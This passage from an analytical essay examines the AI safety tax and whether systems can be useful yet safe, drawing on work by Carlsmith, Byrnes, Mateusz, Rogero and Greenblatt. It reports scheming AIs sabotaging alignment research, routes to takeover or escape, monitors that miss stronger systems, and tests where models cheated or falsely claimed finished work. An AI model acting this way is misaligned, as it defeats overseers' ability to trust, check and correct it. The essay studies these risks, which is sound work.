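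Developers may also not have to pay the safety tax on every task. Ozzie Gooen, in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026), suggests using very expensive, carefully vetted AI agents only for the small share of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much and the rest cost the same as before, the total cost is 0.999 + 0.1 = 1.099 times the original, a tax of about 10%. Companies already do something similar when they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else submit a request.

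The saving depends on recognising the dangerous actions in advance. Some are obvious, such as training a new frontier model. But a catastrophe could also come from many steps that each look routine, and an AI trying to cause one would have strong reason to choose such steps. If the dangerous share turned out to be 5%, the same treatment would make the whole system almost six times as expensive.

It is also unclear whether anyone will accept the tax. Millidge argues that a small tax would rule out a safe product only in a very efficient market. In 2023 Millidge expected the race between Google and Microsoft to settle into a slow, comfortable oligopoly, which has not happened so far. Millidge also wants governments to make the tax compulsory, as they do in other dangerous industries. Byrnes left a blank in his list of solutions for some legal or cooperative arrangement, which led to an exchange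 with the researcher Koen Holtman over whether a low tax or easy enforcement matters more.

### How the tax could change as AI advances

A single figure for the tax applies to one system at one level of capability. In 2024 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed treating the tax as a function of capability instead. For each capability level *C* of a dangerous technology, the function gives the safety level *S* needed to avert the danger.

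Some safety problems only need to be solved once. Engineers learned to send messages over noisy lines with error-correcting codes, and they can reuse that solution indefinitely. Once people find such a solution, the curve for *S* goes flat. Other problems need continuing work. In computer security, each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new ways in, so the curve keeps climbing. Many problems are a mixture of the two. Even error-correcting codes make every message slightly less efficient, and individual security holes can often be fixed completely.

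Cotton-Barratt compares safety and capability by what people spend to reach each, in money or researchers' time. The tax is the ratio of safety spending to capability spending. If the world has spent $100 billion on making AI capable and needs to have spent $10 billion on making it safe, the required tax is 10%.

He expects this ratio to rise and then fall. A weak technology needs little protection, and a fully mature one needs only enough spending to run safety measures that people already understand. In between, people have to pay for both the measures and the research to discover them. The ratio could peak several times, or never rise above its long-run level if researchers finish the safety work early.

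Cotton-Barratt guesses that the tax's peak height matters most for whether people can coordinate to pay it. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% would be fairly easy to pay, while one that reached 1,000 times the spending on capability would take extraordinary cooperation. He ranks suddenness second. If capability jumps, nearly all new work may have to go into safety for a while. The length of the peak also matters, since people may accept a brief sacrifice more readily than a lasting one. He ranks the long-run level last, but competition has the most time to wear down permanent spending.

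Safety also comes in degrees, so he draws a set of curves, called *contours*, each showing the spending needed to keep risk within a given limit. When people understand a problem well, the contours lie close together, because a little extra spending on backups makes a system much safer. For AI they may lie far apart, since nobody knows how hard the problem is. Someone who will accept only a 1% risk might then have to spend far more than someone who will accept 40%.

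Cotton-Barratt places the peak for AI in the period of mild to moderate superintelligence, when AI systems are somewhat to considerably more capable than people. He thinks systems about as intelligent as people will have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to gain power independently, or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, because such a laboratory needs so much computing power. They might instead try to steer an existing laboratory from within, but its staff could watch for this.

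By the time of strong superintelligence, he expects researchers, with AI help, to have worked out most of the general theory and to be able to build minds that think safely by construction and need little supervision. In the middle period, AI is already very dangerous and those methods are still incomplete. AI is also most likely to automate capability research well before safety research during this period, because capability research has clearer measures of success and good safety research may require philosophical judgement.

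This last point means that AI can change its own safety tax, unlike most technologies. Better solar panels, for example, don't help anyone do research or negotiate a treaty. The required tax rises if AI gets good at capability research before safety research, and falls if the order is reversed. AI that helped companies and governments reach agreements would not lower the peak tax, but it would make a high one easier to meet. Cotton-Barratt therefore recommends speeding up these helpful uses and doing the political groundwork before the peak arrives.

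Cotton-Barratt is "not super confident" in the picture and offers it because he would rather be wrong than vague. The curve isn't based on data. The low tax at the start depends on laboratories watching their own systems closely, and the low tax at the end depends on safety methods still working after any change in how people build AI. One commenter doubted that the tax would be low at the end, giving only a 30 or 40% chance that a superintelligence, even one trying to do what people wanted, would be philosophically competent without special effort. If that competence doesn't come with intelligence, the tax might stay high long after the point where Cotton-Barratt expects it to fall.

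### Is there a safe version to buy?

The main objection to the price view is that people can't buy safety before someone has worked out how to provide it, just as car buyers could pay extra for airbags only after somebody had invented them. On Yudkowsky's account in *AGI Ruin*, nobody yet knows how to make powerful AI safe. A falling price for safety in today's systems may not help if, as Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the argument in *On AGI Ruin*, safety strategies that work on weak AI will fail on powerful AI.

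Yudkowsky's own estimate of the alignment tax assumes that an aligned AI can be built. His 2017 page on the Alignment Forum estimates the extra time only for "reasonably attainable" ways of building one. He can therefore put a figure on the extra time and still consistently say that nobody currently knows how to make a safe AI. Much of that time would go into precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, because developers without a deep understanding of their system would have to reinforce everything. The engineers of the Space Shuttle likewise did not know in advance that the O-rings, the rubber seals in its boosters, would be the part that failed.

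Byrnes's scale accommodates the objection. If people know how to make unsafe AI but not safe AI, he calls the tax infinite, the extreme that LessWrong's entry calls Max Tax. This keeps the framework consistent, but his advice to prefer the lowest tax doesn't help until someone finds a design with a finite tax.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that today's language models behave fairly well because they learned mostly by imitating human writing, and people who are nice in writing are usually not plotting betrayal. Developers then train the models further on problems with checkable answers and reward success however the model achieves it. Byrnes describes an "exchange rate" in which the model becomes more competent, but a larger share of its good behaviour is a pretence that it would drop when it had the chance. He thinks better training could improve the rate, but he doesn't know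 whether it could add competence without any increase in pretence. Brain-like AI, the kind he thinks is coming, would not learn by imitation, so it would not start with this good behaviour. He expects it to be ruthless unless there is a conceptual breakthrough, though he considers the problem less hopeless than Yudkowsky does.

Leike answers the objection more directly by treating the search for a solution as itself a cost. Suppose a method would keep working however capable AI became, and finding it would cost *X* dollars, including the alignment tax. If humanity could raise *Y* dollars for the search before it was too late, then in his view all that matters is whether *Y* is greater than *X*. This is the right comparison if such a method exists and could be found in time with enough money, but Leike doesn't estimate *X* or argue that it is finite.

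Cotton-Barratt counts research as part of safety spending from the start, so a missing design appears on his graph as a steep, high stretch of the curve. The graph can therefore represent an unsolved problem, but it is less suited to one that no budget could solve in time. He acknowledges that some safety work can begin only once AI reaches a certain level, and that some of it may take time to think through.

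In such cases people may have to delay AI to make it safer. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) considers slowing development to give alignment researchers more time. Slowing down would mean giving up some of the benefits of faster progress for a better chance of finding a safe design.

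## The case for a range of systems both safe enough and useful enough

AI systems in the middle region could help researchers do more with any extra time they are given. Some writers who hope for such systems would stop at a certain level of capability, while others would let some abilities grow very strong and keep the rest weak.

### The sweet spot and the spicy zone

Carlsmith thinks AI systems in the sweet spot, which can help greatly but can't disempower humanity, could do many kinds of safety work. They could run alignment experiments, close the security holes that an escaped AI would use, forecast the risks of training the next model, and help rival governments check that neither is cheating on an agreement. Like Christiano, Carlsmith expects many such improvements to add up, and calls the sum a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

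Carlsmith thinks safety research needs help from AI because capability research will get it anyway. Each better AI system helps companies build the next one. If safety research still depends on human labour, it will fall behind unless people hold capability research back for a long time.

The danger threshold depends on safeguards, so a system can stop being safe enough without becoming more capable if its developer relaxes the monitoring or unlocks the computers it runs on.

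The resulting strategy is to reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, and use the AI systems for safety work. Staying there is difficult because it means not building stronger systems. If the world will tolerate only one pause of, say, two years, Carlsmith sees a case for taking it at this stage, because earlier systems couldn't do as much with the time and later ones could overpower the people using them. But an early pause could also make a later one easier, because governments would have practised the negotiations and set up the inspections. Carlsmith also admits that people are right to be sceptical of anyone who plans to race to the edge of danger and promises to stop at the last moment.

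Carlsmith calls the range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone". AI systems there could disempower humanity, and people rely on them to choose not to. These systems can still do safety work if people have learned enough about shaping their motives. The danger is greater if a few AI systems could take over by any of several easy routes than if thousands would have to cooperate on one difficult plan. Carlsmith doubts that limits on what an AI can do will be enough to contain a superintelligence, so anyone who wants to build one will probably have to pass through the spicy zone.

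### More than one kind of capability

In a comment, the alignment researcher John Wentworth accepted Carlsmith's single scale of capability only as a toy model. He also objected to how Carlsmith separates how capable a developer's AI is from how capable it could be while remaining safe. He disagreed that most measures change only one of the two. Each developer also has its own values for these two quantities, and humanity's survival depends on all the developers.

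Carlsmith replied that an earlier essay had already named several of these complications, including the number of developers and the many kinds of capability. After trying more complicated schemes, Carlsmith decided that the simple one was useful enough to justify its omissions, since risk tends to grow with capability and safety has to keep up. This is a reasonable defence of using the scale to organise a discussion, but the scale is less help in judging a particular system, whose abilities may be very uneven.

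In *Bounded AI might be viable*, written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis in 2025, Mateusz gives each AI ability its own scale. Some combinations of abilities are strong enough to deliver much of the benefit people hope to get from superintelligence, and some create a risk of catastrophe. Systems in the "Goldilocks Zone" are strong enough to deliver that benefit without creating that risk. Mateusz expects them to have "spiked" profiles, with some abilities very high and others low.

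Measuring capabilities separately can reveal systems that are both useful enough and safe enough, even when a single scale shows none. Suppose that finding new drugs takes a score of 7 out of 10 in chemistry, and that causing a catastrophe takes 7 in chemistry and 5 in persuasion. A system that scores 9 in chemistry and 2 in persuasion can find new drugs but can't cause the catastrophe. Someone who measures only chemistry would miss this possibility, because both thresholds would be at 7 with no room between them.

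Mateusz's own example is a laboratory assistant that searches for possible drugs and tests them in glassware or on organoids, small lab-grown tissues that imitate organs. Mateusz lists what the assistant must and must not be able to do.

- **Required abilities:** It has to understand the scientific literature, use research tools, turn what it reads into a range of chemicals to search, and design laboratory tests and correct them when something goes wrong.
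- **Forbidden abilities:** It must not have a good grasp of human psychology and social life, which it could use to persuade people, or the computer engineering skills to copy itself or escape to other machines.

A trustworthy person or a conventional computer program also has to check that each experiment is safe before the assistant runs it. The assistant favours drugs similar to those people have already tested. When a drug looks promising, researchers put it through full animal and human trials and think hard about harms that might appear only after years or only in unusual patients.

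The two kinds of protection deal with different dangers. An assistant that doesn't understand people will have trouble talking its supervisors into something, but it could still recommend a terrible drug, which the checks and trials are there to catch. If it searches through enough chemicals for one that scores well on tests, it may find one that harms patients in a way those tests don't measure.

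Neither list mentions poisons, but an assistant that understands which molecules heal people will probably also know a good deal about which ones kill them, and a developer can't easily require one kind of knowledge and forbid the other. Mateusz counts medical research among the "high-risk" fields, where very beneficial abilities are hard to separate from unacceptably dangerous ones. The Goldilocks Zone depends on developers being able to separate the two. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that a narrow system can be very valuable, but it never had the broad abilities that a developer would need to remove from a general one.

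Mateusz wants developers to be able to interrupt a system if they aren't sure it is weak enough. This works only if people notice the harm before it becomes unacceptable and still have time to stop it. That may be possible with an explosion hazard in the laboratory, but not with a drug whose side effects appear ten years later. This is one reason the assistant needs long trials as well as an off switch.

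Mateusz also discusses a stranger proposal, though not entirely seriously. Developers would train a scientist AI only on research translated into Sumerian, a language that died out thousands of years ago. A weaker AI would translate the scientist AI's answers into English, but only those about medicine. The scientist AI couldn't manipulate the staff directly, and if it escaped, new Sumerian text on the internet would give it away. Even if it had abilities outside medicine, the scheme would limit how it could use them.

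One commenter doubted that developers know how to build an AI that reasons superbly in a narrow field but can't reason well about taking over the world, and added that rivals would build dangerous systems anyway. Mateusz replied that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on what kind of AI is in use, and that this might be possible to change. If bounded systems proved valuable enough, the race to build unbounded ones might become somewhat less attractive. Mateusz presents the idea as a conjecture and leaves open whether the zone exists. A system could also leave the zone later, by learning new things or because someone put it to a different use.

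### Avoiding the combination of three traits

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reduces AI's many abilities to three traits, which are *autonomy* (the ability to act independently), *generality* (breadth) and *intelligence* (competence at mental tasks). Aguirre sees the most acute danger in systems with very high levels of all three and would keep them off limits. The remaining systems are "Tool AI", which people can control.

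The easiest tools to control have only one of three traits, which are autonomy, generality and intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable within one game. Systems with two traits are more useful and need more care. A self-driving car acts by itself in a narrow field, while an expert system that only answers questions can be broad and very intelligent but does nothing unless asked.

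Carlsmith's strategy requires someone to stop in the sweet spot, and Aguirre proposes a way to make stopping more attractive than continuing. A company whose AI combined all three traits would face strict liability, meaning it would have to pay for any harm the system caused even if it had not been careless. In some cases its executives could face criminal charges. The company could avoid this by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it had strong enough guarantees of safety. Governments would also cap the computing power behind any AI output, initially at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ per second. Aguirre accepts that his proposal would delay some cures and calls this "a real cost".

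The three traits are hard to keep apart. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that pushing any of them very far tends to raise the others, and that a very general and capable AI may be easy for someone to make autonomous. For example, a programmer can take a system that only answers questions, ask it over and over what to do next, and have another program carry out each answer. Narrow jobs can also require broad knowledge. Aguirre notes that driving is nominally a narrow task, but a car needs extensive understanding of the world to do it reliably enough.

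In March 2025, Aguirre thought people could probably manage Tool AI, at least while it stayed about as powerful as the best systems of the time. The OpenAI agents that resolved the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026 were well beyond that level. The argument for the three-trait rule may still hold, but Aguirre's reassurance about the tools it would allow does not necessarily apply to the tools companies can build now.

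### Using each system to make the next one safe

A middle region would be useful even if people eventually wanted AI far above it, because bootstrapping could start there and continue one system at a time. *Success without dignity*, an earlier statement of this hope, suggests that roughly human-level AI might be easy to align, though it might also be "fiendishly hard". If it were easy, safe systems could come to greatly outnumber unsafe ones. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies have effectively admitted they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI can improve itself.

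Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe the plan step by step in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*.

1. Developers build an AI research agent, Agent 0, and confirm that it isn't *scheming*, meaning secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own.
2. Agent 0 and human researchers work out how to align Agent 1, which is somewhat more capable. They then estimate the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming.
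3. If the estimate is good enough, Agent 1 goes to work, and its tasks include the research and the estimate for Agent 2.
4. The cycle continues, with people doing a smaller share of the research each time.

The hope is that if every step is small, each agent will be able to align the next. But smaller steps mean more handovers. If each handover independently had a 95% chance of going well, the chance of ten in a row going well would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

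The plan could fail because Agent 0 is already scheming and sabotages the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, in which case people would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues focus on a third possibility, in which the research looks successful but contains a serious mistake that nobody notices. This could happen even if no AI had bad intentions.

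Alignment research involves many judgements that people tend to get wrong, such as what a laboratory honesty test implies about behaviour in the world. If developers train an agent on human approval, it learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are disproportionately ones that reviewers miss. Combining test results is also difficult. Suppose a developer runs five tests for scheming, each with a 10% chance of missing it. The chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000 if the tests are independent, but 1 in 10 if they all share the same blind spot.

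Other sciences have recovered from errors of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but they abandoned the idea because of experiments and a better theory. But in alignment, developers might release a dangerous agent because of a mistaken safety assessment before anyone corrected it.

Current systems misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of attempts. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, so these figures don't show how often the models mislead people in ordinary research. Many such errors are also fairly easy to catch now, but the concern is harder work, where catching them would require judgement that people lack.

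Mateusz excludes automating alignment research as a whole from the Goldilocks Zone. Setting reliable limits on an AI's effects in a field requires knowing the field well, and people understand alignment too poorly for that. Mateusz would still let a bounded AI do parts of the research that people can check. For example, it could write the code for an experiment while people decide what the result means.

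Even that division is less clear than it looks. An agent writing the code for a test of scheming might put "scheming test" in the name of a file the tested model can read, which would let the model know it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues give this as an example of a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make and a reviewer might not think to look for.

Mateusz excludes the application Carlsmith considers most important. Carlsmith hopes AI will take over more and more of alignment research, but the Goldilocks Zone includes only the pieces that people can verify. How much bootstrapping a bounded AI can do therefore depends on how much of the research consists of such pieces.

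### How the sweet spot could fail

Carlsmith describes three ways the sweet spot might be of no use. One is that it may not exist, which is called the "no sweet spot view". People who hold this view conclude that humans must solve alignment before AI can help much. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders thought in early 2024 that people could not do even this at their present level of intelligence. They wanted a long pause in AI development while people found ways to enhance their own minds.

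A range of systems both safe enough and useful enough might exist but be too narrow to use, given how fast AI is advancing. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, for instance, predicts no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert research and the large-scale use of powerful AI agents.

Or people might have plenty of time in the sweet spot and still be unable to get the AI systems to do the useful work they are capable of. One possible reason is that nobody can tell good alignment research from bad, which makes it impossible to train or instruct an AI to produce the good kind. Another is that an AI seeking power works hard on capability research while secretly sabotaging safety research. Better checking would help in both cases, but in the second the AI would be trying to get around it.

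A commenter on Carlsmith's essay imagined an AI offering a theory of how AI minds work. The theory might make many correct predictions but contain one error, accidental or deliberate, that led people to lose control. The commenter didn't know whether anyone could spot the error, but thought such a theory would be hard to construct. Carlsmith concludes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that "we have a real shot" and that there are many ways to fail.

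### Smart enough to help, too weak to rebel

In October 2025 Joe Rogero published *Against Muddling Through*, a series of posts criticising plans that leave most alignment work to AI. In one post, he denies that there will be AIs "smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel". He was responding to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, about AIs that surpass the best human experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy.

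Rogero thinks there is about a 60% chance that such abilities, combined with the speed and number of today's AI systems, would be enough to take over the world. The main argument rests on what these AIs would come to understand. Human instructions are full of conflicts and ambiguities. An AI that asked a person about every conflict would never get anything done, so it has to judge for itself which ones matter. An AI that is good at reconciling competing aims can probably do the same with its own. It would also spend the equivalent of years studying what AIs want. Rogero is more than 90% confident that an AI able to solve alignment would be able to wonder why it should solve it.

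Greenblatt accepts much of this. He doesn't expect people to hand over all safety research to AIs too weak to rebel, because AIs trusted with the whole job could take over almost by definition. But he thinks weaker AIs could do a lot of helpful work while people keep them under control. He also hopes that people can align AIs only just capable enough to be handed the research, even if they couldn't directly align vastly superhuman ones.

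In Carlsmith's terms, Greenblatt wants partial help from AIs in the sweet spot and a full handover just inside the spicy zone. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that a handover is safest when the AIs are only slightly above the minimum capability it requires. One reason, according to Redwood's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, is that AIs that can do more powerful reasoning out of human sight are more likely to end up deceiving their developers and working against them.

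Rogero thinks partial help wouldn't achieve much, because meaningful progress on alignment itself would require a catastrophically dangerous level of competence. Another commenter compared alignment to an excavation. If the site is all sand, many ordinary diggers can clear it, but if there is bedrock under the sand, more diggers won't help. The commenter expected bedrock. Greenblatt's hope requires a fair amount of alignment work to be like sand, though the systems could also help in other ways, such as by making a longer pause possible.

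The deeper disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Rogero calls an AI aligned if a superintelligence would steer the world in much the same direction whether it followed the AI's wishes or a human's. The wishes that count are those each would have after learning more and thinking longer. On this view, an AI that falls short has a reason to take control and will do so once it is clever enough, so making it 30% aligned instead of 20% gains nothing.

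Greenblatt asks for much less than an AI that people could trust with unlimited power over the future. An AI is aligned enough for his purposes if it reliably pursues the aims people intended when they rely on it to do safety research and manage the risks. It must not scheme, must make a real effort on work that people can't easily check, and must stay this way as it thinks about its own goals.

This explains why one of Rogero's replies seems decisive to only one side. Rogero said that if people could build a powerful AI without misaligned goals, they wouldn't need it to solve alignment. That follows if aligning the research AI and aligning a superintelligence are the same achievement. But if the research AI only has to meet Greenblatt's standard, people could succeed with it and still need its help to align a superintelligence.

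Rogero and Greenblatt also disagree about facts, which definitions can't settle. Rogero says that nobody knows how to give an AI specific goals, whether the AI is weak or strong. Greenblatt thinks that developers may be able to avoid scheming in AIs at the level he has in mind, with dedicated effort or possibly by default. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned on several measures as they became more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. This mildly supports Greenblatt's view that alignment can improve by degrees. It is unlikely to persuade Rogero, because an AI that was hiding its opposition could do well on tests of its behaviour.

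Rogero allows in a footnote that a bounded design, with some combination of narrowness and corrigibility, might be enough without full alignment. He considers that combination well out of reach of current methods.

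## How a gradual trade-off can end in a yes-or-no answer

Each safety measure may reduce an AI system's capability only slightly, yet the total reduction can still determine whether any system is both safe enough and capable enough for a job. Similarly, each crate stacked on a lorry adds only a little height, but the lorry either fits under the next bridge or doesn't. So Byrnes can be right that every safety proposal has a dial for trading safety against capability, while Yudkowsky is also right that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act.

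### Three meanings of "sharp"

When people call the choice between safety and usefulness sharp, they may mean that the trade-off curve has a *jump*, where a small gain in safety causes a large loss of usefulness. Suppose the biology assistant can spend up to €100 on an order without approval, and the cheapest chemical it needs costs €100. Lowering the limit to €99 makes the assistant barely any safer but stops all its unsupervised experiments.

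They may instead mean that the alignment tax is infinite, so the safe system could never do the job. This can happen without a jump, because an approval-bounded agent's chance of finding a move like Move 37 could shrink gradually to zero as its overseer became stricter.

Or they may mean that the two thresholds leave no room between them. The either-or view depends on this meaning, which is compatible with a smooth curve and a small, finite tax. A developer could make up for the lost capability by starting with a stronger system, but the stronger system would be dangerous.

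Each claim needs different evidence. A developer can look for a jump by testing one system at many settings. Showing that a tax is infinite requires explaining why more resources would never help. Showing that there is no room requires estimating both thresholds, which nobody can do by studying the alignment tax alone.

### The width of the middle region

Suppose capability lies on a single scale and there are no safeguards yet. If *U* is the usefulness threshold and *D* is the danger threshold, the middle region between them has width *D* − *U*.

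Safeguards move both ends. They raise the danger threshold by some amount *g*, but they also cost some capability *t*, because a system with safeguards does the job only as well as an unrestricted system that is *t* points weaker. To be useful, the system must therefore start at *U* + *t*. This gives

width = (*D* + *g*) − (*U* + *t*)

or, in a different order, (*D* − *U*) + (*g* − *t*). The first bracket is the width without safeguards and the second is what the safeguards add.

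Suppose *U* = 10, *D* = 9 and *g* = 2. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Without safeguards, the width is −1, so there is no middle region. With safeguards, the result depends on how much they reduce capability.

| Capability cost *t* | Job possible from | Catastrophe possible from | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 11 | 0.1 |
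| 1.1 | 11.1 | 11 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 | 11.5 | 11 | −0.5 |

The width shrinks by as much as *t* grows, and nothing unusual happens to the system when *t* passes 1. Only the answer to the developer's question changes. A system can be both useful and safe enough when *t* is 0.9, but not when it is 1.1.

Even the safeguards that reduce capability by 1.5 points are worthwhile in one sense, since they add 2 points of safety. They raise the width from −1 to −0.5, but it is still negative, so there is still no middle region. Someone who says that these safeguards are worth the lost capability and someone who says that no safe system can do the job would both be correct.

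The width of the range often depends more on the job than on the tax. With the lowest-tax safeguards in the table, a modest piece of safety research with a usefulness threshold of 8 would have a width of 2.5. A pivotal act with a threshold of 20 would have a width of −9.5, and removing the tax entirely would raise that only to −9. A lower tax can make the width positive when the two thresholds are close together, but not when the job's usefulness threshold is far above the danger threshold. This helps explain why Byrnes puts so much weight on lowering the tax and Yudkowsky so little.

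Uncertainty about the thresholds can also make the answer unclear. If *D* might be anywhere from 8 to 10, the safeguards with the lowest alignment tax leave a width somewhere between −0.5 and 1.5, so two people could agree exactly on the tax and still reasonably disagree about whether a middle region exists. They could also disagree because one accepts more risk, since each tolerated level of risk has its own danger threshold, much as it has its own contour on Cotton-Barratt's graph. Even if the width is positive, how long the region lasts depends on how fast capability grows.

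Many safeguards can be made stronger or weaker, so *g* and *t* change together. Suppose people review the system's work for a few hours each day. The first hour raises the danger threshold by 1, the second by 0.6, the third by 0.3 and the fourth by 0.1, and further hours add nothing. Each hour also lowers capability by 0.2 points. With the same *U* and *D*, the width is −1 without review, rises to 0.3 with three hours, and falls back to −0.2 with six. The developer should stop adding hours when the next one would lower capability by more than it raises the threshold. Someone who tried only no review and six hours would conclude that no middle region existed.

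### What the single scale leaves out

Abilities don't rise and fall together, as Mateusz's uneven ability profiles show. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. The danger of losing control of it would be negligible because it could do little else. A high score on the scale would exaggerate the car's danger, and a low one would understate its usefulness.

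The scale also treats a system as if it did one thing at a time. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that some combinations of individually safe requests are unsafe. A person could get a list of ingredients from one AI and a method from another, neither of them dangerous alone. A developer who tested each request separately would set the danger threshold too high.

The formula treats *g* as a fixed number, but a monitor that catches a weak system's tricks may miss a stronger system's. In the example, the safeguards have to work on systems at level 10.5 or above. If a developer measured *g* on systems at level 6, its true value at 10.5 could be well below 2. The alignment tax *t* also varies by task. Waiting for approval hardly affects the usefulness of an assistant that writes a weekly report, but it would make an assistant that has to stop a cyberattack within seconds useless.

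Finally, a threshold simplifies a risk that usually rises gradually. People have to choose the point at which the risk becomes too high. If they insist on zero risk, that alone can create an either-or choice.

### When the definitions rule out the middle

A theorem about AI systems that check computer programs shows how this can happen. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan define three properties for systems that either solve a problem or abstain, for example by answering "don't know".

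- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain as often as it likes, but every answer it gives must be correct.
- A group of people *trust* the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. Trust concerns what people assume, so they can trust an inaccurate system or distrust an accurate one.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. If it answers partly at random, it needs only some chance of solving each one. A single problem that a person can solve and the system never can is enough to disqualify it.

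No system can have all three properties. It can have at most two.

The proof takes a particular checker, A, and uses a program, G, designed to defeat it. A reads a program's code and reports that the program always finishes, that it doesn't always finish, or that the answer is unknown. In the simplest case, A itself always finishes. G works as follows.

1. G runs A on G's own code.
2. If A reports that G finishes, G loops for ever.
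3. If A reports anything else, G stops at once.

If A reported that G finishes, G would loop forever and the report would be false. An accurate checker would never make that report, so G always reaches the third step and stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore prove that G finishes, but A can never report it. Because a person can solve a problem that the checker can't, the checker doesn't have human-level reasoning.

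The proof depends on trusting that A is accurate. Without that trust, a person can show only that G finishes *if* A is accurate. The theorem therefore allows a system to be both accurate and human-level, as long as nobody is in a position to assume that it is accurate. Developers could also train a new checker to handle G, but someone could then write a similar program about the new checker.

Panigrahy and Sharan show that their result still holds when the definitions are relaxed in several ways. The checker can already abstain, and letting it answer at random makes no difference. Adding a time limit doesn't help either. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program that a person can prove in a few lines won't finish within *T* steps, but an accurate checker has to run for almost *T* steps to establish this. They also replace accuracy with *calibration*, which requires the program's true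 chance of finishing to be within 0.25 of the probability that the checker answers "finishes". For any calibrated checker that always finishes, there is a program that is at least 99% likely to finish but on which the checker must abstain every time. A related proof covers checkers that look for harmful behaviour.

The definitions could also be relaxed in other ways. Panigrahy and Sharan say that under looser meanings of the three terms, a system might have all three properties and still be useful in practice, and that even a system subject to the theorem could solve a vast number of interesting problems. The definition of human-level reasoning is the obvious one to relax, because it allows no exceptions. If it required a system to solve only 99.9% of the problems that people bring to it, the proof would no longer apply, since it only constructs specific problems that the system can't solve.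 A laboratory assistant that never solved G could still find new drugs. In the width formula, the strict definition sets the usefulness threshold too high for any accurate and trusted system to reach.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, reaches a similar limit and then shows how to work within it. A gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. One rule forbids an operation that Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. Consider a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe only if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled. Seeing the program open the safe would prove it unsafe, but no amount of watching it run without doing so would prove it safe. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that approves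 programs only on evidence a machine can check cannot approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

But a gatekeeper rarely has to approve every safe program. It needs a checkable list that contains all the programs it must allow and none that it must refuse. This closely resembles the middle region, because the required programs set how useful the gatekeeper has to be and the forbidden ones set how dangerous it may be. No such list exists if the gatekeeper has to allow all safe programs, but the list is easy to check if it only has to allow programs that load a number and return it. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, accepts the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

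Those rejections are a safety tax. Pérez-Acle measured it for tiny model machines, using a crude rule that rejects any machine whose design contains the forbidden operation. The rule accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states but only 47.3% of those with five. Machines this small can be sorted exactly into safe and unsafe, so a better rule would have rejected fewer safe ones.

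### Systems that change themselves

An AI that rewrites its own code seems to bring back a stricter either-or. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program behaves in a given way, unless all programs do or none do. A self-modifying AI is a series of programs, and a rule turns each one into the next. If the rule depends only on how the current version behaves, then whether the next version will be safe is a fact about the current version's behaviour. Under some technical conditions, including that the rule can turn a safe program into an unsafe one, Rice's theorem then implies that no algorithm can decide, for every version, whether the next one will still meet the same standard of safety.

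A stronger claim is that people can have certified safety or generality, but not both. The argument is that a certificate can last only if the system stops changing what it does, and that a system that has stopped changing is no longer general.

The argument depends on strong meanings for its main words. The certificate has to be infallible, and the method that issues it has to work for every system. "General" has to mean free to rewrite itself in any way a computer could carry out. An AI that could do every office job but couldn't alter its own code would not count as general.

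Even with these meanings, it doesn't follow that the system has to stop changing. Imagine a program that only returns the number 1, and suppose that each update raises the number by one. Every version behaves differently from the one before, so the system never stops changing. Yet it takes only a line or two to prove that no version will ever open the safe. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every self-modifying system, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular systems, including ones whose makers allow only the kinds of change they know how to check. Such a system is a bounded design, and its makers give up some possible improvements in return for the proof.

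*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws the same distinction, despite its title. It treats such results as limits on any general procedure for certifying alignment, and accepts that some restricted systems and some properties may be easy to verify.

A system can also be safe when no one can certify that it is. Carlsmith's sweet spot depends on what a system can do. Developers might find strong evidence that a system can't copy itself to other computers, even if they can't prove how it would behave in every possible situation. Theorems about certifying behaviour therefore don't show that the middle region is empty, although they limit how sure anyone can be that a particular system is in it.

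### No risk, or a little

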